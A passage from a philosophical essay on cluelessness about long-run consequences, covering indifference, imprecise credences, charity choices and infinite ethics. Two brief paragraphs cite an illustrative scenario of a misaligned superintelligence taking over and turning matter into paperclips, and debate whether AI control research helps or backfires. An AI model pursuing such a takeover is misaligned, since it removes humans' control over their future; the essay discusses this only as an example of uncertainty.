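Hájek would deny that either hypothesis is true, since both are about what would happen. But the argument works equally well without them if the agent's credence in a dictator *given* that she helps equals her credence in one *given* that she goes to the pub.

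Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, objects that exact equality is too strong a requirement. Someone who helps the old lady is more likely to be her friend five years later, to have met her children, or to have fallen in love with her son. Greaves can partly answer this, because she counts an effect as foreseeable if the agent has clear overall reason to think it more likely on one option than on the other. Falling in love with the son would then count as a foreseeable effect, though few people would think of it when deciding whether to help.

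Under Friederich's weaker condition, cluelessness is simple if the agent has no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of either option would tend to be *substantially* better. This describes the old lady's case more realistically, but it no longer makes the expected difference between those consequences exactly zero. When the stakes are a hundred thousand times the value of the crossing, a difference in probability of one in 100,000 is substantial, and the agent may have no reason to believe in such a small difference without having a reason to rule it out.

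Friederich also suggests that simple cluelessness is to be expected when the causal link between an act and an effect is *sensitive*, meaning that small changes in the surrounding circumstances would break it. Flipping a switch lights a lamp in any weather, so that link is fairly insensitive. Stopping at the crossing leads to the birth of a particular child only if countless other things happen just as they do, and people rarely have any reason to connect an effect like that with one option rather than the other. There are exceptions, such as Friederich's example of a traveller who reaches an unmarked fork and knows that only one of the roads leads to her boat. Her choice makes a large and insensitive difference, but she is simply clueless about which road to take.

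### The principle of indifference

Greaves accepts that her argument requires some form of the *principle of indifference*, which says that if someone's evidence doesn't favor any of several competing propositions over the others, they should have equal credence in each. Lenman thinks this principle is false, as do many philosophers of probability, and he rejects the symmetry argument for that reason.

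Greaves uses an example about books to show what is wrong with the principle of indifference. Someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that every book there has a cover of a single colour. You have no evidence about whether the book is red or not red, so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. But you also have no evidence about which of the possible colours it is. If there are ten, the principle gives red a probability of 1/10 instead. There is also no correct list of colours to use, since nothing settles whether turquoise is a separate colour from blue and green.

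The same problem arises with quantities, even when both descriptions seem natural. If a 60-mile drive takes between one and two hours, the average speed is between 30 and 60 miles an hour. Spreading your credence evenly over the possible times gives a probability of 1/2 that the drive takes less than an hour and a half, and so averages more than 40 miles an hour. Spreading it evenly over the possible speeds gives the same event a probability of 2/3.

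Greaves replies that these contradictions refute only the unrestricted principle, and that nearly every true principle is a special case of some false one. If you know only that someone is about to toss a coin, any credence in heads other than 1/2 seems arbitrary. Without some such principle, we could not criticize someone who was 90% confident, for no reason, that helping old ladies leads to dictators. She adds that patients can learn from a medical trial how likely a treatment is to work only by combining the results with a starting probability, which researchers usually spread evenly over the possibilities. That argument will persuade only those who share her Bayesian view of statistics, on which trials are meant to guide people's credences.

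She admits that nobody knows how to state the right restrictions. But the principle seems safer in the roadside case than in the bookshelf case. The contradiction about the book arises because we can divide "not red" into many colours while leaving "red" whole. If we divide the story in which helping leads to a dictator into stories about a European dictator, an Asian one and so on, we can divide the mirror-image story in the same way, and the two sides still match. The roadside case also only requires the principle to make two credences equal, not to determine how high either should be.

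Hájek is sceptical of Greaves's appeal to indifference even in simple cases. Someone who shares his doubts could still defend expected value by saying that nobody has given the person at the roadside any reason to think dictators more likely if she helps, so she may keep her original estimate of +10. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on the person telling stories about dictators. But this defence shows only that she *may* ignore the distant effects, not that someone with lopsided credences would be making a mistake.

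### Large benefits and patterns of action

If the symmetry isn't exact, perhaps a large enough benefit can make up for it. Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, argues that some short-run benefits are so large that people should pursue them however uncertain the long run is. His main example is a suicide bomber with a nuclear device in Manhattan. Stopping the bomber will change who is born and may lead to another Hitler, but it will also save millions of lives, and nobody would be relieved to hear of the explosion. Cowen denies that we can rely on most small disturbances to cancel out, contrary to the view Greaves attributes to him.

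Cowen discusses a case of Lenman's in which Allied commanders must choose between two beaches for the D-Day landings. One beach is probably much better than the other, but they have no idea which, and landing on one of them will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks this is at best an extremely weak reason to choose the other. Cowen changes the example so that landing on one of the beaches will kill a hundred civilians, and then the commanders should obviously choose the other.

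By the symmetry argument, the dog should decide between the landings just as the civilians do, since the military consequences contribute zero to the difference. Cowen suspects that people resist this because they judge the landings to be only roughly equal. Someone who thinks Mozart and Beethoven are roughly equal doesn't have to call Beethoven the greater composer when a new two-minute piano piece by Beethoven is discovered, though fifty new symphonies might justify that judgment.

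A large benefit can outweigh a larger imbalance in the distant effects than a small one can. But as Burch-Brown (2014) points out in *Clues for Consequentialists*, larger actions may also have larger hidden consequences. Cowen also argues that even slight knowledge of a major consequence can settle a choice. If one beach would be better in a very unlikely windstorm, and the commanders know nothing else that favours either, they should land there. This is right, but the same reasoning also supports the opposing view, because a slight reason to think that a good deed makes a much later catastrophe more likely could outweigh all the good the deed visibly does.

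Cowen also suggests that the future might be short. If an asteroid is about to destroy civilisation, only the short-run benefits remain, and he thinks this possibility should decide the matter if everything else is incalculable. However, this treats the incalculable effects as if they were zero. A 1% chance of a short future in which an action saves a million lives contributes 10,000 expected lives, and the distant effects in the other 99% of cases could easily outweigh that in either direction. We would need something like the symmetry argument to set those effects aside.

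Burch-Brown relies on statistics for her own claim that types of action have knowable tendencies, and she recommends strategies based on the patterns that tend to turn out better. The average of many die throws is easy to predict, even though no single throw is. She notes that reasoning about actions this way requires assuming that their consequences behave as if they came from an underlying probability distribution. That may happen when the small influences on a result are numerous and largely independent, but she admits that it is difficult to say exactly when. People have thrown enough dice to check the assumption for dice, but they have to rely on general arguments like Shiller's for the effects of kindness over five centuries.

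### A fact about the action or about the evidence?

Defenders of expected value say that it isn't meant to raise the chance of picking the best option, even if what matters is how things turn out. In an example of Frank Jackson's, a doctor can give a patient one of three drugs. The first would relieve his complaint without curing it. One of the other two would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. With invented values of 80 for relief, 100 for a cure and −1,000 for death, each of the risky drugs has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450. She should clearly give him the first drug, although she knows that one of the others would have better consequences.

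This is a good reason to act on expected value, but it also shows that expected value doesn't measure how good the consequences are. It also varies between people in the same situation. If a passer-by has seen a van with failed brakes coming down the hill, helping the old lady across has a lower expected value for him than for someone who hasn't seen it, even though both have calculated correctly.

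Lenman complains that the zero in the symmetry argument comes from total ignorance and shouldn't be treated like a zero that comes from knowing that nothing important will follow. Both zeros lead to the same choice, but more information would be worth more in the first case. In the random-walk model, the sum of the distant effects has a standard deviation of 1,000 units. An adviser who could reveal that sum would improve the result by about 394 units on average, nearly forty times the value of the crossing, because he would save the agent from the worse option almost half the time. If she already knew that nothing distant depended on her choice, his advice would be worth nothing. So a believer in expected value can explain why a zero that comes from ignorance is troubling, even though it doesn't change what the agent should do.

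The adviser can reveal the sum only if there is one. If the realists about counterfactuals are right, one action really is better (or they tie), and expected value is a way of coping without that knowledge. If Hájek is right, the adviser could report at most the chances. He proposes that his chance-weighted average is the action's objective moral value, rather than an estimate of some deeper fact about which action is better. This would give actions a definite value, provided that there is one privileged set of chances reaching into the far future and that whole futures have definite values to average.

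The version based on credences replaces the question of which action is better with the question of which action the agent's evidence favours, and its answer is only as definite as that evidence. Hájek thinks consistent credences aren't enough, since a person could consistently be certain that kindness brings ruin. He takes seriously the idea of using the credences that the evidence supports, but describes the theory of such credences as still rudimentary. This hardly matters at the crossing, because nothing in the evidence connects distant dictators with one option rather than the other. Someone deciding whether to pay for mosquito nets is in a harder position, because saving children's lives affects the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad.

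## What if the evidence supports no single probability?

Paying for mosquito nets involves what Greaves calls *complex cluelessness*, in contrast to the simple cluelessness of the road crossing. Someone choosing between actions A and B is in this position when three conditions hold:

1. She has some reasons to think that A's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than B's.
2. She has other reasons to think that B's would tend to be much better than A's.
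3. It is unclear how she should weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated nets. Evaluators who recommend it mostly count the deaths it prevents among children under five. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for another sixty years or so, and may later have children. Parents who expect their children to survive may also have fewer of them, so the population may grow by less than the number of lives saved. If it does grow, the harm to others from overpopulation might outweigh the benefit to the child. Greaves thinks we can neither dismiss this possibility nor be confident of it. She also cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments in poor countries have less reason to provide them.

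The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few aren't symmetrical. Someone with inconclusive arguments for and against a claim doesn't need to have a credence of exactly 1/2 in it, just as a doctor with two conflicting scans doesn't have to conclude that the chance of a tumour is 50%.

### A range instead of a number

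Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, discusses Daniel Ellsberg's famous urn. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red than if it is black. The same people would rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No single probability for black explains both choices, because the first suggests it is below 1/3 and the second suggests it is above 1/3.

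We can describe such people with a *credence set* (also called a "representor"), a set of probability functions that represents someone whose evidence supports no single one. Every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3. The urn is a mild case, because nothing favours either black or yellow and someone who accepts the principle of indifference could give each of them 1/3, whereas the case of the nets doesn't have that symmetry.

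Suppose that paying for nets has a foreseeable advantage of 100 over some other use of the money. It also has a side effect on later generations that is worth either +1,000 or −1,000. (All these numbers are invented.) If *p* is the probability that the side effect is good, the difference in expected value is

100 + 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 2,000*p* − 900.

The nets are subjectively better if *p* is above 0.45 and worse if it is below. If the evidence supports nothing more exact than the range 0.3 to 0.7, the difference is anything from −300 to +500.

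The two options are not exactly equal. If they were, a slightly better net would make the donation the better choice. But a net that adds 10 to the foreseeable advantage only moves the range to between −290 and +510, which still includes both positive and negative numbers.

A range of probabilities doesn't always prevent a comparison. Its effect depends on how large the uncertain side effect is compared with the foreseeable advantage of 100:

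| Size of the side effect (good or bad) | Nets are better if *p* is above | Difference in expected value for *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 | +20 to +180 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | −300 to +500 |
| 10,000 | 0.495 | −3,900 to +4,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49995 | −399,900 to +400,100 |

With a side effect of 200, the nets are better for every probability in the range. But if the side effect is a million, we couldn't say whether the nets are better even if we narrowed *p* to between 0.499 and 0.501.

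### Nets or wishes

Thousands of people lined the streets of San Francisco while Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia in 2013, foiled a staged bank robbery as Batman's sidekick. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes like his to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. Mogensen cites estimates that the same money would buy more than 1,600 mosquito nets and save the lives of one or two young children. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that people who want to do the most good should give to charities that save lives.

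Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow if all the consequences count. The research he describes conflicts even on whether saving lives makes the population larger or smaller. Many studies find that falling birth rates fully offset the lives saved, and others find that they offset only some of them. The Gates Foundation holds that saving children now makes the population smaller. A larger population would put more strain on nature, but larger populations have historically also produced more inventions. Healthier children may also speed up economic growth, although the evidence on this is mixed too.

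All of this could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom, who assumes that the value of the future is the sum of the welfare in it. On Bostrom's conservative estimate of how many people could one day live, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, raising the risk by one part in 10¹⁶ would cancel the benefit of saving a child. Nobody can estimate the effect of a thousand nets on extinction risk that precisely.

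So Mogensen thinks that a reasonable person's credence set should include at least one probability function on which granting wishes has the higher expected value. He combines this with *maximality*, the rule that an option is permissible unless some other option has higher expected value on every function in the set. It follows that someone who cares only about the total good doesn't have to prefer either the nets or the wishes.

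The argument depends on how widely the probabilities should spread, and Mogensen admits he can't prove that they should spread as widely as it requires. He describes a counterexample by James Joyce, a philosopher of probability, to the simple rule that a person's credences should cover every chance her evidence leaves open. Someone draws a coin from an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards its grey side, another equally biased towards its black side. The chance that this coin lands grey side up could be almost anything, yet the right credence is exactly 1/2. No replacement for the rule is generally accepted, and people can't always tell exactly what their evidence is.

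Mogensen therefore appeals to the intuition that the evidence about the nets is too ambiguous to rule out a preference for wishes, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. Singer's defenders might answer that it is at least as intuitive that saving a life is better. But that intuition is only about the child, so we can't use it to choose probabilities for effects over the next thousand years.

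### Is the action's value indefinite, or only the evidence?

Each number in the range from −300 to +500 is an average of the two possible results, weighted by one of the probabilities that the evidence allows. The results themselves are outside the range, since the nets turn out either 1,100 better than the alternative or 900 worse. The range leaves unsettled which option is subjectively better, but it doesn't show that neither is objectively better. If realists about counterfactuals are right, there is a fact about which option is objectively better. Hájek denies this because of his argument about counterfactuals, not because the evidence is imprecise.

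It is also disputed whether the evidence about the nets fails to support a single number. It may support exactly one value of *p*, perhaps 0.52, that nobody can work out. The donor is then like someone guessing the number of coins in a sealed jar. Or the evidence may permit several exact credences, so that one person can settle on 0.4 and another on 0.6 without either making a mistake. The nets would then be subjectively worse by 100 for the first person and better by 300 for the second. Greaves mentions both possibilities as more orthodox alternatives to credence sets.

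Hájek prefers the word "indeterminacy" to "cluelessness", which makes sense only if the evidence warrants an imprecise state of mind. If it does, the donor has no further fact about her evidence to discover.

But his word describes her present state of mind better than it describes the action. Hájek wants to judge actions by objective chances, and if the side effect has a 0.62 chance of being good, the nets are better by 340 on that standard, even though her evidence doesn't show this. An adviser who knew the chance could tell her so. The action would lack a definite expected value of any kind only if there were no objective chance either.

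Philosophers who accept credence sets also disagree about what to say when the members of a set favour different options. On Mogensen's reading, it is false that the donor prefers the nets, false that she prefers the wishes, and false that she is indifferent. On the view Greaves finds most promising, it is indeterminate whether she may choose the nets. Greaves thinks this best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, since the donor wants to do what is permissible but there is no definite fact about what that is. The disagreement is much like the one between Lewis and Stalnaker over whether "the coin would have landed heads" is false or indeterminate.

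### Consequences nobody has thought of

The donor in the example at least knew what the side effect might be and how much it would be worth. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people usually know neither. *Unawareness* means having conceived of possible outcomes only coarsely, or not at all. He is writing for people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, however far away or far in the future. We can set out his argument in three premises:

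1. To prefer A to B for the sake of its total consequences, a person needs grounds for expecting A's consequences to be better overall, including those she hasn't thought of.
2. Suppose that she can make her picture of the consequences more precise in several equally defensible ways, and that some of them favour A and others B. Then she has no such grounds, and no grounds for calling A and B equal either.
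3. Everyone's picture of the total consequences of any action is coarse enough for this to happen.

It follows that nobody has a reason, based on total consequences alone, to choose any action over any other.

Under the first premise, a person can follow a rule of thumb such as "save lives when it's cheap" without certainty or a calculation of expected value. But if she follows the rule because it does the most good overall, she needs some reason to think that it does.

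For the second premise, DiGiovanni gives the example of a takeover by an artificial superintelligence with the wrong goals. This outcome includes many possible futures. In some, the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and in others it leaves 1% of the reachable universe to humans. Suppose the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 100 (these values are invented). If we think the paperclip future is four times as likely as the other, the outcome is worth 20 on average. If we think it is a quarter as likely, the average is 80. DiGiovanni uses both weightings and holds that we are in no position to choose between them.

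DiGiovanni uses the range from 20 to 80 to represent our inability to weigh the possibilities against each other, not our uncertainty about a true expected value somewhere within it. If we were only uncertain about the true value, we could assign a probability to each number in the range, take the average, and have a single number again. He grants that the endpoints are arbitrary too and calls his model the "least bad formalization of our vague epistemic state". Each completely described future could still have a definite value, which someone able to conceive of them all could take into account.

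The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which DiGiovanni supports partly by considering how people come to think of possible consequences. People differ in whether they mostly notice consequences that make action look good or ones that make it look risky, and their reading and friends also affect what occurs to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor has thought of ten considerations of equal weight, seven for the nets and three against. If she has noticed half of the considerations on each side, there are 14 for and 6 against in total. If she has noticed 70% of those for and 30% of those against, there are 10 on each side. If she has noticed 70% and 15%, there are 10 for and 20 against. To work out which total is right, she would need to know how much she tends to overlook on each side, and nobody has measured that.

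Dividing the future into categories that cover every possibility doesn't solve the problem. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future already produce 1,024 categories, and each still contains both very good and very bad futures. So the donor has to decide how likely those futures are within each category, without having conceived of most of them.

DiGiovanni applies the argument to research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. Such research might reduce the risk that AI systems take power from humans, but it might also make AI companies complacent. He guesses that it could change the probability that such systems colonise space by anywhere from −2 to +1 percentage points. He says he made these numbers up to illustrate his point that nobody has grounds for more exact ones. Greaves and William MacAskill, whom he quotes, are more confident.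 They doubt that any reasonable credence set includes a probability function on which efforts to reduce the risk from AI save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly underestimates the ways such efforts could backfire.

He separates two requirements: the outcome people aim for must really be better, and their efforts must bring it about without causing something worse. The nets do well on one of these, since there is good evidence that they prevent deaths from malaria. But the effects of a different population on the next thousand years are as unclear as before.

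### The case for a single number

Greaves describes a simple reply to all this, which she thinks may be correct. A rational person somehow settles on a credence for every relevant possibility, then compares expected values as usual. People will reach different conclusions, but each can still act on the consequences. She adds that her three conditions also apply to choosing a degree, having children or giving up caffeine. Most people make such decisions somewhat arbitrarily and aren't especially troubled by it. If it isn't reasonable to be paralysed by those decisions, perhaps the same is true of decisions about mosquito nets.

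DiGiovanni answers that everyday choices need less precision. Someone who gives up caffeine wants to sleep better and feel well, and she can find out within a month whether it works. Her rough estimates are good enough because small errors wouldn't change her decision. Her choice is like the first row of the table, where the nets were better for every probability from 0.3 to 0.7. Choices that affect everyone for all time are more like the last row.

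Another defence of precision rests on forecasters' records. People who put exact probabilities on political events do better than chance, even on questions they know little about. Rounding good forecasters' numbers to a few broad categories makes the forecasts worse. This suggests that vague hunches contain information, which a person loses by answering only "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7". A donor whose hunches about population were as good as a forecaster's hunches about elections might well be able to tell 0.4 from 0.6. With a side effect of 1,000, that would be enough to decide whether to pay for the nets.

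With a side effect of a million, she would have to tell 0.4999 from 0.5, and there is no evidence that forecasters can do that for questions of this kind. Forecasters also learn from their results, such as when an election shows within a year whether they were right, but nobody has scored a forecast of a donation's total effect over the next thousand years. So the forecasting record is a good reason to distrust very wide ranges in familiar subjects, but only a weak reason to trust an exact number here.

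Defenders of precision can also explain, without using credence sets, why the nets seem more troubling than a coin toss. A person might have a credence of 0.5 both that a fair coin will land heads and that the nets' side effect will be good. Studying the coin's history wouldn't change the first credence, but a week of reading about population could easily change the second, which makes it *fragile*. On this view, she does have a best guess about the nets, and she should be bothered by how little she has done to improve it.

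In the worked example, paying for the nets has an expected advantage of 100 when *p* is 0.5. Suppose that research would move *p* to either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. At 0.3, she would spend the money on the alternative and gain nothing. At 0.7, she would buy the nets and gain 500. Doing the research first is therefore worth 250 on average, which is 150 more than buying the nets without it. That increase is larger than the whole foreseeable advantage, so she should spend more time researching population and less on the exact number of deaths each net prevents.

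This is good advice when research can make progress. But the calculation assumed that 0.3 and 0.7 were equally likely results. If 0.3 had a 70% probability, the expected value of buying the nets now would be 0.7 × (−300) + 0.3 × 500 = −60, and the alternative would be better. Someone who couldn't choose a single *p* may also be unable to choose these weights.

Perhaps she could just take the midpoint of the range. The trouble is that the midpoint depends on how she divides up the question. Suppose that the side effect is good if the nets enlarge the population and a larger one is better, or if they shrink it and a smaller one is better. Her evidence supports a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 that the nets enlarge the population. It supports a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 that a larger one is better. If she treats the two questions as independent and takes the midpoint for each, 0.7 and 0.4, she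 gets

*p* = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46,

and the nets come out better by 20. But if she first works out every value of *p* that her evidence allows, she gets a range from 0.26 to 0.58. Its midpoint is 0.42, which makes the nets worse by 60. Neither method is obviously more natural than the other. DiGiovanni accepts that any range is arbitrary to some extent, but asks why that should be a reason to make an even more arbitrary guess.

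Credence sets also have a serious problem, because evidence may never narrow them. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might include every possible starting view in her set. One of these starts as if the coin had already landed tails 1,001 times and heads once. After 1,000 heads in a row, this view gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2 on the next toss, and a view that started with more imagined tails still makes tails more likely. However many heads she sees, some views in her set will give heads a probability below 1/2. She can avoid this by leaving out absurd views, but then she has to say which ones are absurd, which is easy enough for the coin. For the effect of population on human extinction, almost all the disagreement is over which views are reasonable, and a few that change very slowly with evidence could leave the comparison unsettled after a century of research.

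### Do unknown effects cancel?

Some people accept that there are many consequences nobody has thought of, but they apply the symmetry argument from the road crossing and conclude that these consequences cancel in expectation.

DiGiovanni replies that people have some information about what they are missing, because they know that biases affect what they notice. They don't know which way these biases point overall, but he denies that this is a reason to treat the overall bias as zero. The symmetry argument would work only if people had the kind of knowledge available in Joyce's coin example, where a credence of exactly 1/2 was right because the person knew that every coin in the urn had an opposite. If someone had filled the urn in an unknown way, perhaps with a preference for grey, it would be much less clear that 1/2 was the only reasonable credence.

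Still, the claim that unknown effects cancel is fairly convincing for consequences that nobody has conceived of. A defender could say that an unknown bias is equally likely to point either way, and DiGiovanni needs a reason to reject this that wouldn't also rule out the symmetry argument at the crossing. The claim is much less convincing for consequences that people know about but understand poorly. Economists have studied how population affects invention, and ecologists have studied how it affects other species. A donor who treats these effects as zero ignores evidence because it is hard to add up.

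### Doing good in the near term

Friederich thinks people who pay for nets can answer the worry about population without settling any of this. He distinguishes three versions of the worry by how sensitive the effects are to small changes in circumstances.

One version of this worry is that saving lives in poor countries leads to ecological collapse almost whatever else happens. Writers such as William Vogt in 1948 and Paul Ehrlich in 1968 held views like this. Since then, life expectancy has risen, child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen, and catastrophes on the scale they predicted haven't occurred, partly because farming has improved. Friederich concludes that people can study decades of evidence about this worry and donate accordingly.

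Another version is that nets do harm in the places where charities hand them out. People can study this too, and the charity evaluator GiveWell has looked at whether the nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets for nets, lead to unequal treatment within communities, or take skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It found that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the benefits.

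In the remaining version, a net might save a child who, through a long series of coincidences, becomes a brutal military leader. Friederich treats this as simple cluelessness, so he thinks donors can set it aside.

These are good answers for a donor who cares about the next few decades. They don't fully answer Mogensen, because some of the effects he describes fit none of the three versions well. If healthier children lead to faster growth and faster growth leads to earlier invention, that connection may hold in a wide range of circumstances, unlike the coincidence of the future military leader. But its effect on the risk of extinction won't show up in GiveWell's data or in seventy years of development statistics. Friederich's second and third answers remove some of the reasons for expecting harm, which might narrow a credence set, but they don't bring the uncertainty anywhere near one part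 in 10¹⁶.

In a 2020 lecture that Friederich discusses, Greaves recommended responding to complex cluelessness differently, by choosing actions for their long-term effects from the start, such as trying to prevent human extinction. Friederich doubts that this avoids the problem. Research on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might limit global warming, but it might also weaken governments' determination to cut emissions and so lead to more warming in the end. Reducing stocks of nuclear weapons might make a first strike more tempting, and research on dangerous viruses might cause the pandemic it was meant to prevent. Each of these effects could occur in many different circumstances, so they aren't like the military leader example either. Researchers can at least study the past record of the nets, whereas even a small trial of the spraying could affect how hard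 governments try to cut emissions.

Friederich also points out that complex cluelessness doesn't require the reasons to balance exactly. A donor may lean towards the nets and still find it very hard to weigh the considerations, and he thinks such cases are troubling because of this difficulty. Someone with a precise credence of 0.46 and someone with a set of credences centred near it could both say they lean slightly towards the nets but find the weighing very hard. They would disagree only about whether that leaning makes the nets subjectively better.

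Better evidence would settle only part of the dispute about the nets. Suppose we knew for certain that a donation would lead to ten more people in the next century, all with good lives, and leave everyone else very slightly worse off. Mogensen notes that there are powerful arguments for counting additional good lives as valuable in themselves, while debates about overpopulation often seem to assume that only average welfare matters. So even with no probability in doubt, we would still have to decide whether the future with the donation is better than the one without it.

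## Would the value of the future be definite if every fact about it were fixed?

Suppose the all-knowing adviser gives the person at the roadside two complete histories, one that follows from helping and one that follows from going to the pub. She can read off who lives in each, when, and how well their lives go, so she no longer needs counterfactuals or probabilities. She still has to judge which history is better. If each life has a welfare score and there are finitely many people, she might add up the scores. But this can fail if the histories contain infinitely many people, or if they contain different numbers of people and an additional life has no exact value.

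### Totals in an infinite universe

Several leading theories in cosmology imply that the universe contains infinitely many people. In *Infinite ethics*, Bostrom (2016) explains why this is a problem for anyone who adds up value. Such a universe contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, and a person can change only a finite amount of either. In standard arithmetic, infinity plus 10 is still infinity, so neither the old lady's safe crossing nor a massacre would change the total.

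*Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023) describes the usual solution, which is to subtract one history's value from the other's at each location and add up the differences. A location can be a person or a position in space and time.

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| History B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
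| A minus B | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to +1, so A is better. Almost everyone who has tried to extend totals to infinite worlds accepts this result. If an action affects only finitely many locations, we can compare outcomes by looking only at those locations.

That may be our situation. On some versions of the standard cosmological model, random fluctuations will go on producing brains, and even whole galaxies, forever, and tiny changes in gravity now could affect which ones appear. Without such fluctuations, an action could probably affect only finitely many lives, because no signal travels faster than light and the universe seems to be heading for a state in which life as we know it is impossible. In a talk on his paper *Chaos, add infinitum*, Wilkinson estimates how far small gravitational changes could grow. If someone survives who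 would otherwise have died, their movements very slightly change the pull of the other planets on the Earth. After 170 million years the Earth is typically about a metre from where it would have been, and after 300 million years about a billion kilometres.

If the differences in value between two histories never stop, their sum can depend on the order in which they are added. With infinitely many +1s and −1s, adding two +1s for every −1 makes the sum rise without limit, and adding two −1s for every +1 makes it fall without limit. The natural order starts here and now and covers a growing region or a lengthening period. Under the *overtaking* rule, one history is better than another if, after some date, its running total stays higher forever.

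### Why chaotic effects break the repair

Suppose that helping starts 10 ahead because of the safe crossing, and each later effect adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. This is the random walk from before, but now it never ends. The probability that helping has been ahead the whole time is about 8% after 10,000 effects and 0.8% after a million, and it shrinks towards zero. A head start of a million lives would only delay the first change of lead. The lead changes infinitely often, so neither history stays ahead permanently and the overtaking rule doesn't rank them.

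This is different from ordinary cluelessness. If the effects stop after a million, the sum has a final value and one history is better (or they tie), even though nobody knows which. But if the effects never stop, the sum has no final value, so the adviser could list every term and still have no better history to name.

If we ignore dates and compare histories only by how many people live at each level of welfare, then all endless, chaotic histories are equally good, and it never matters whom anyone saves. That follows because, as Wilkinson points out, such a history has infinitely many people at every level that has a real chance of occurring.

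A weaker kind of impartiality avoids this result but leads to another problem. Askell (2018), in *Pareto principles in infinite ethics*, defends the *Pareto principle*, which says that one world is better than another containing the same people if some of them are better off in it and nobody is worse off. Wilkinson adapts one of her arguments to chaotic futures. Suppose for simplicity that the helping history and the pub history have nobody in common, and each contains infinitely many people at welfare 1 and infinitely many at welfare 0.

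1. Assume that Help is at least as good as Pub.
2. Raise half of the people at 0 in Help to 1. By the Pareto principle, the result, Help+, is better than Help.
3. Lower half of the people at 1 in Pub to 0. The result, Pub−, is worse than Pub.
4. Pub− and Help+ still have infinitely many people at each level and nobody in common, exactly like Help and Pub. If it doesn't matter who the people are or where they live, Pub− must be at least as good as Help+.
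5. So Pub is better than Pub−, which is at least as good as Help+, which is better than Help, which is at least as good as Pub. Pub is then better than itself.

The assumption in step 1 must be false. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that Pub isn't at least as good as Help either. So neither is better, and they aren't equally good.

Wilkinson concludes that we should let positions in space and time matter. He proposes measuring the area between the running total and zero, counting area below zero as negative. If helping is usually ahead by a lot, the area is positive even though the lead keeps changing. He says in the talk that for chaotic effects the area is certain to grow without limit in one direction or the other, so one history is always better.

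That isn't right for a plain walk of +1s and −1s. However much positive area has built up, a later stretch below zero will eventually be long and deep enough to outweigh it, and the same is true of negative area, so the area also changes sign forever. The simple version in Wilkinson's talk therefore doesn't restore a definite ranking. This doesn't refute his paper, because he describes that version as very simplified, and the full version covers space as well as time.

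Wilkinson admits in the paper's abstract that the way out has "peculiar implications about how aggregation works". His example is that it would be better to benefit the people of every second year than the people of every third year, even if the two groups are equally large infinite sets of similar people. For any finite group, it makes no difference when the people live.

Judging worlds by the position of value can also conflict with judging them by people's welfare. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, explains that no view can hold both that a world always gets better when value rises in every region and that it always gets better when every person's welfare rises. In one world, for example, one person lives in each year, at welfare 2. In a second world, the same people are each at welfare 3 but are spread out, so that only one lives every two years. Everyone is better off in the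 second world, but each two-year period contains 3 units of welfare instead of 4, so someone who adds up value by date has to call it worse.

The two actions may still be comparable in expected value. At each position in the far future, the probability of each level of welfare may be the same whether she helps or goes to the pub. Under Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule for comparing risky options, she can then ignore those positions, leaving only the crossing's +10. Helping can therefore be subjectively better even if no history it could lead to is better than any history that going to the pub could lead to. The rule gives no answer in some cases, such as an action that changes the probability of an endless civilisation with infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones.

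### Is there a complete ranking anyway?

Someone could insist that, of any two histories, one must be better or both must be equally good, even if the running total never settles. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, gives a mathematical way to make this true by measuring futures with the *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinite numbers of many sizes. He writes the total of 1 + 1 + 1 + … as ω. The total of 2 + 2 + 2 + … is then 2ω, and taking one unit from one person in the first series leaves ω − 1, so even a small change alters the total.

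To give every series a value, he needs an *ultrafilter*, which sorts all the sets of dates into large and small. For any set, either it or the set of all other dates counts as large, and these choices have to be consistent with each other. One future is better than another if its running total is higher on a large set of dates. For example, the running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, so the series has an infinite positive value if the set of odd dates counts as large and an infinite negative value if the set of even dates does.

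Ord prefers to call a comparison definite only when every ultrafilter gives the same result. On this view, it is indeterminate whether this series is above zero, but adding 7 to one of its terms definitely makes the series 7 greater. Similarly, a safer crossing definitely improves the helping history, but it can remain indeterminate whether that history is better than the pub history.

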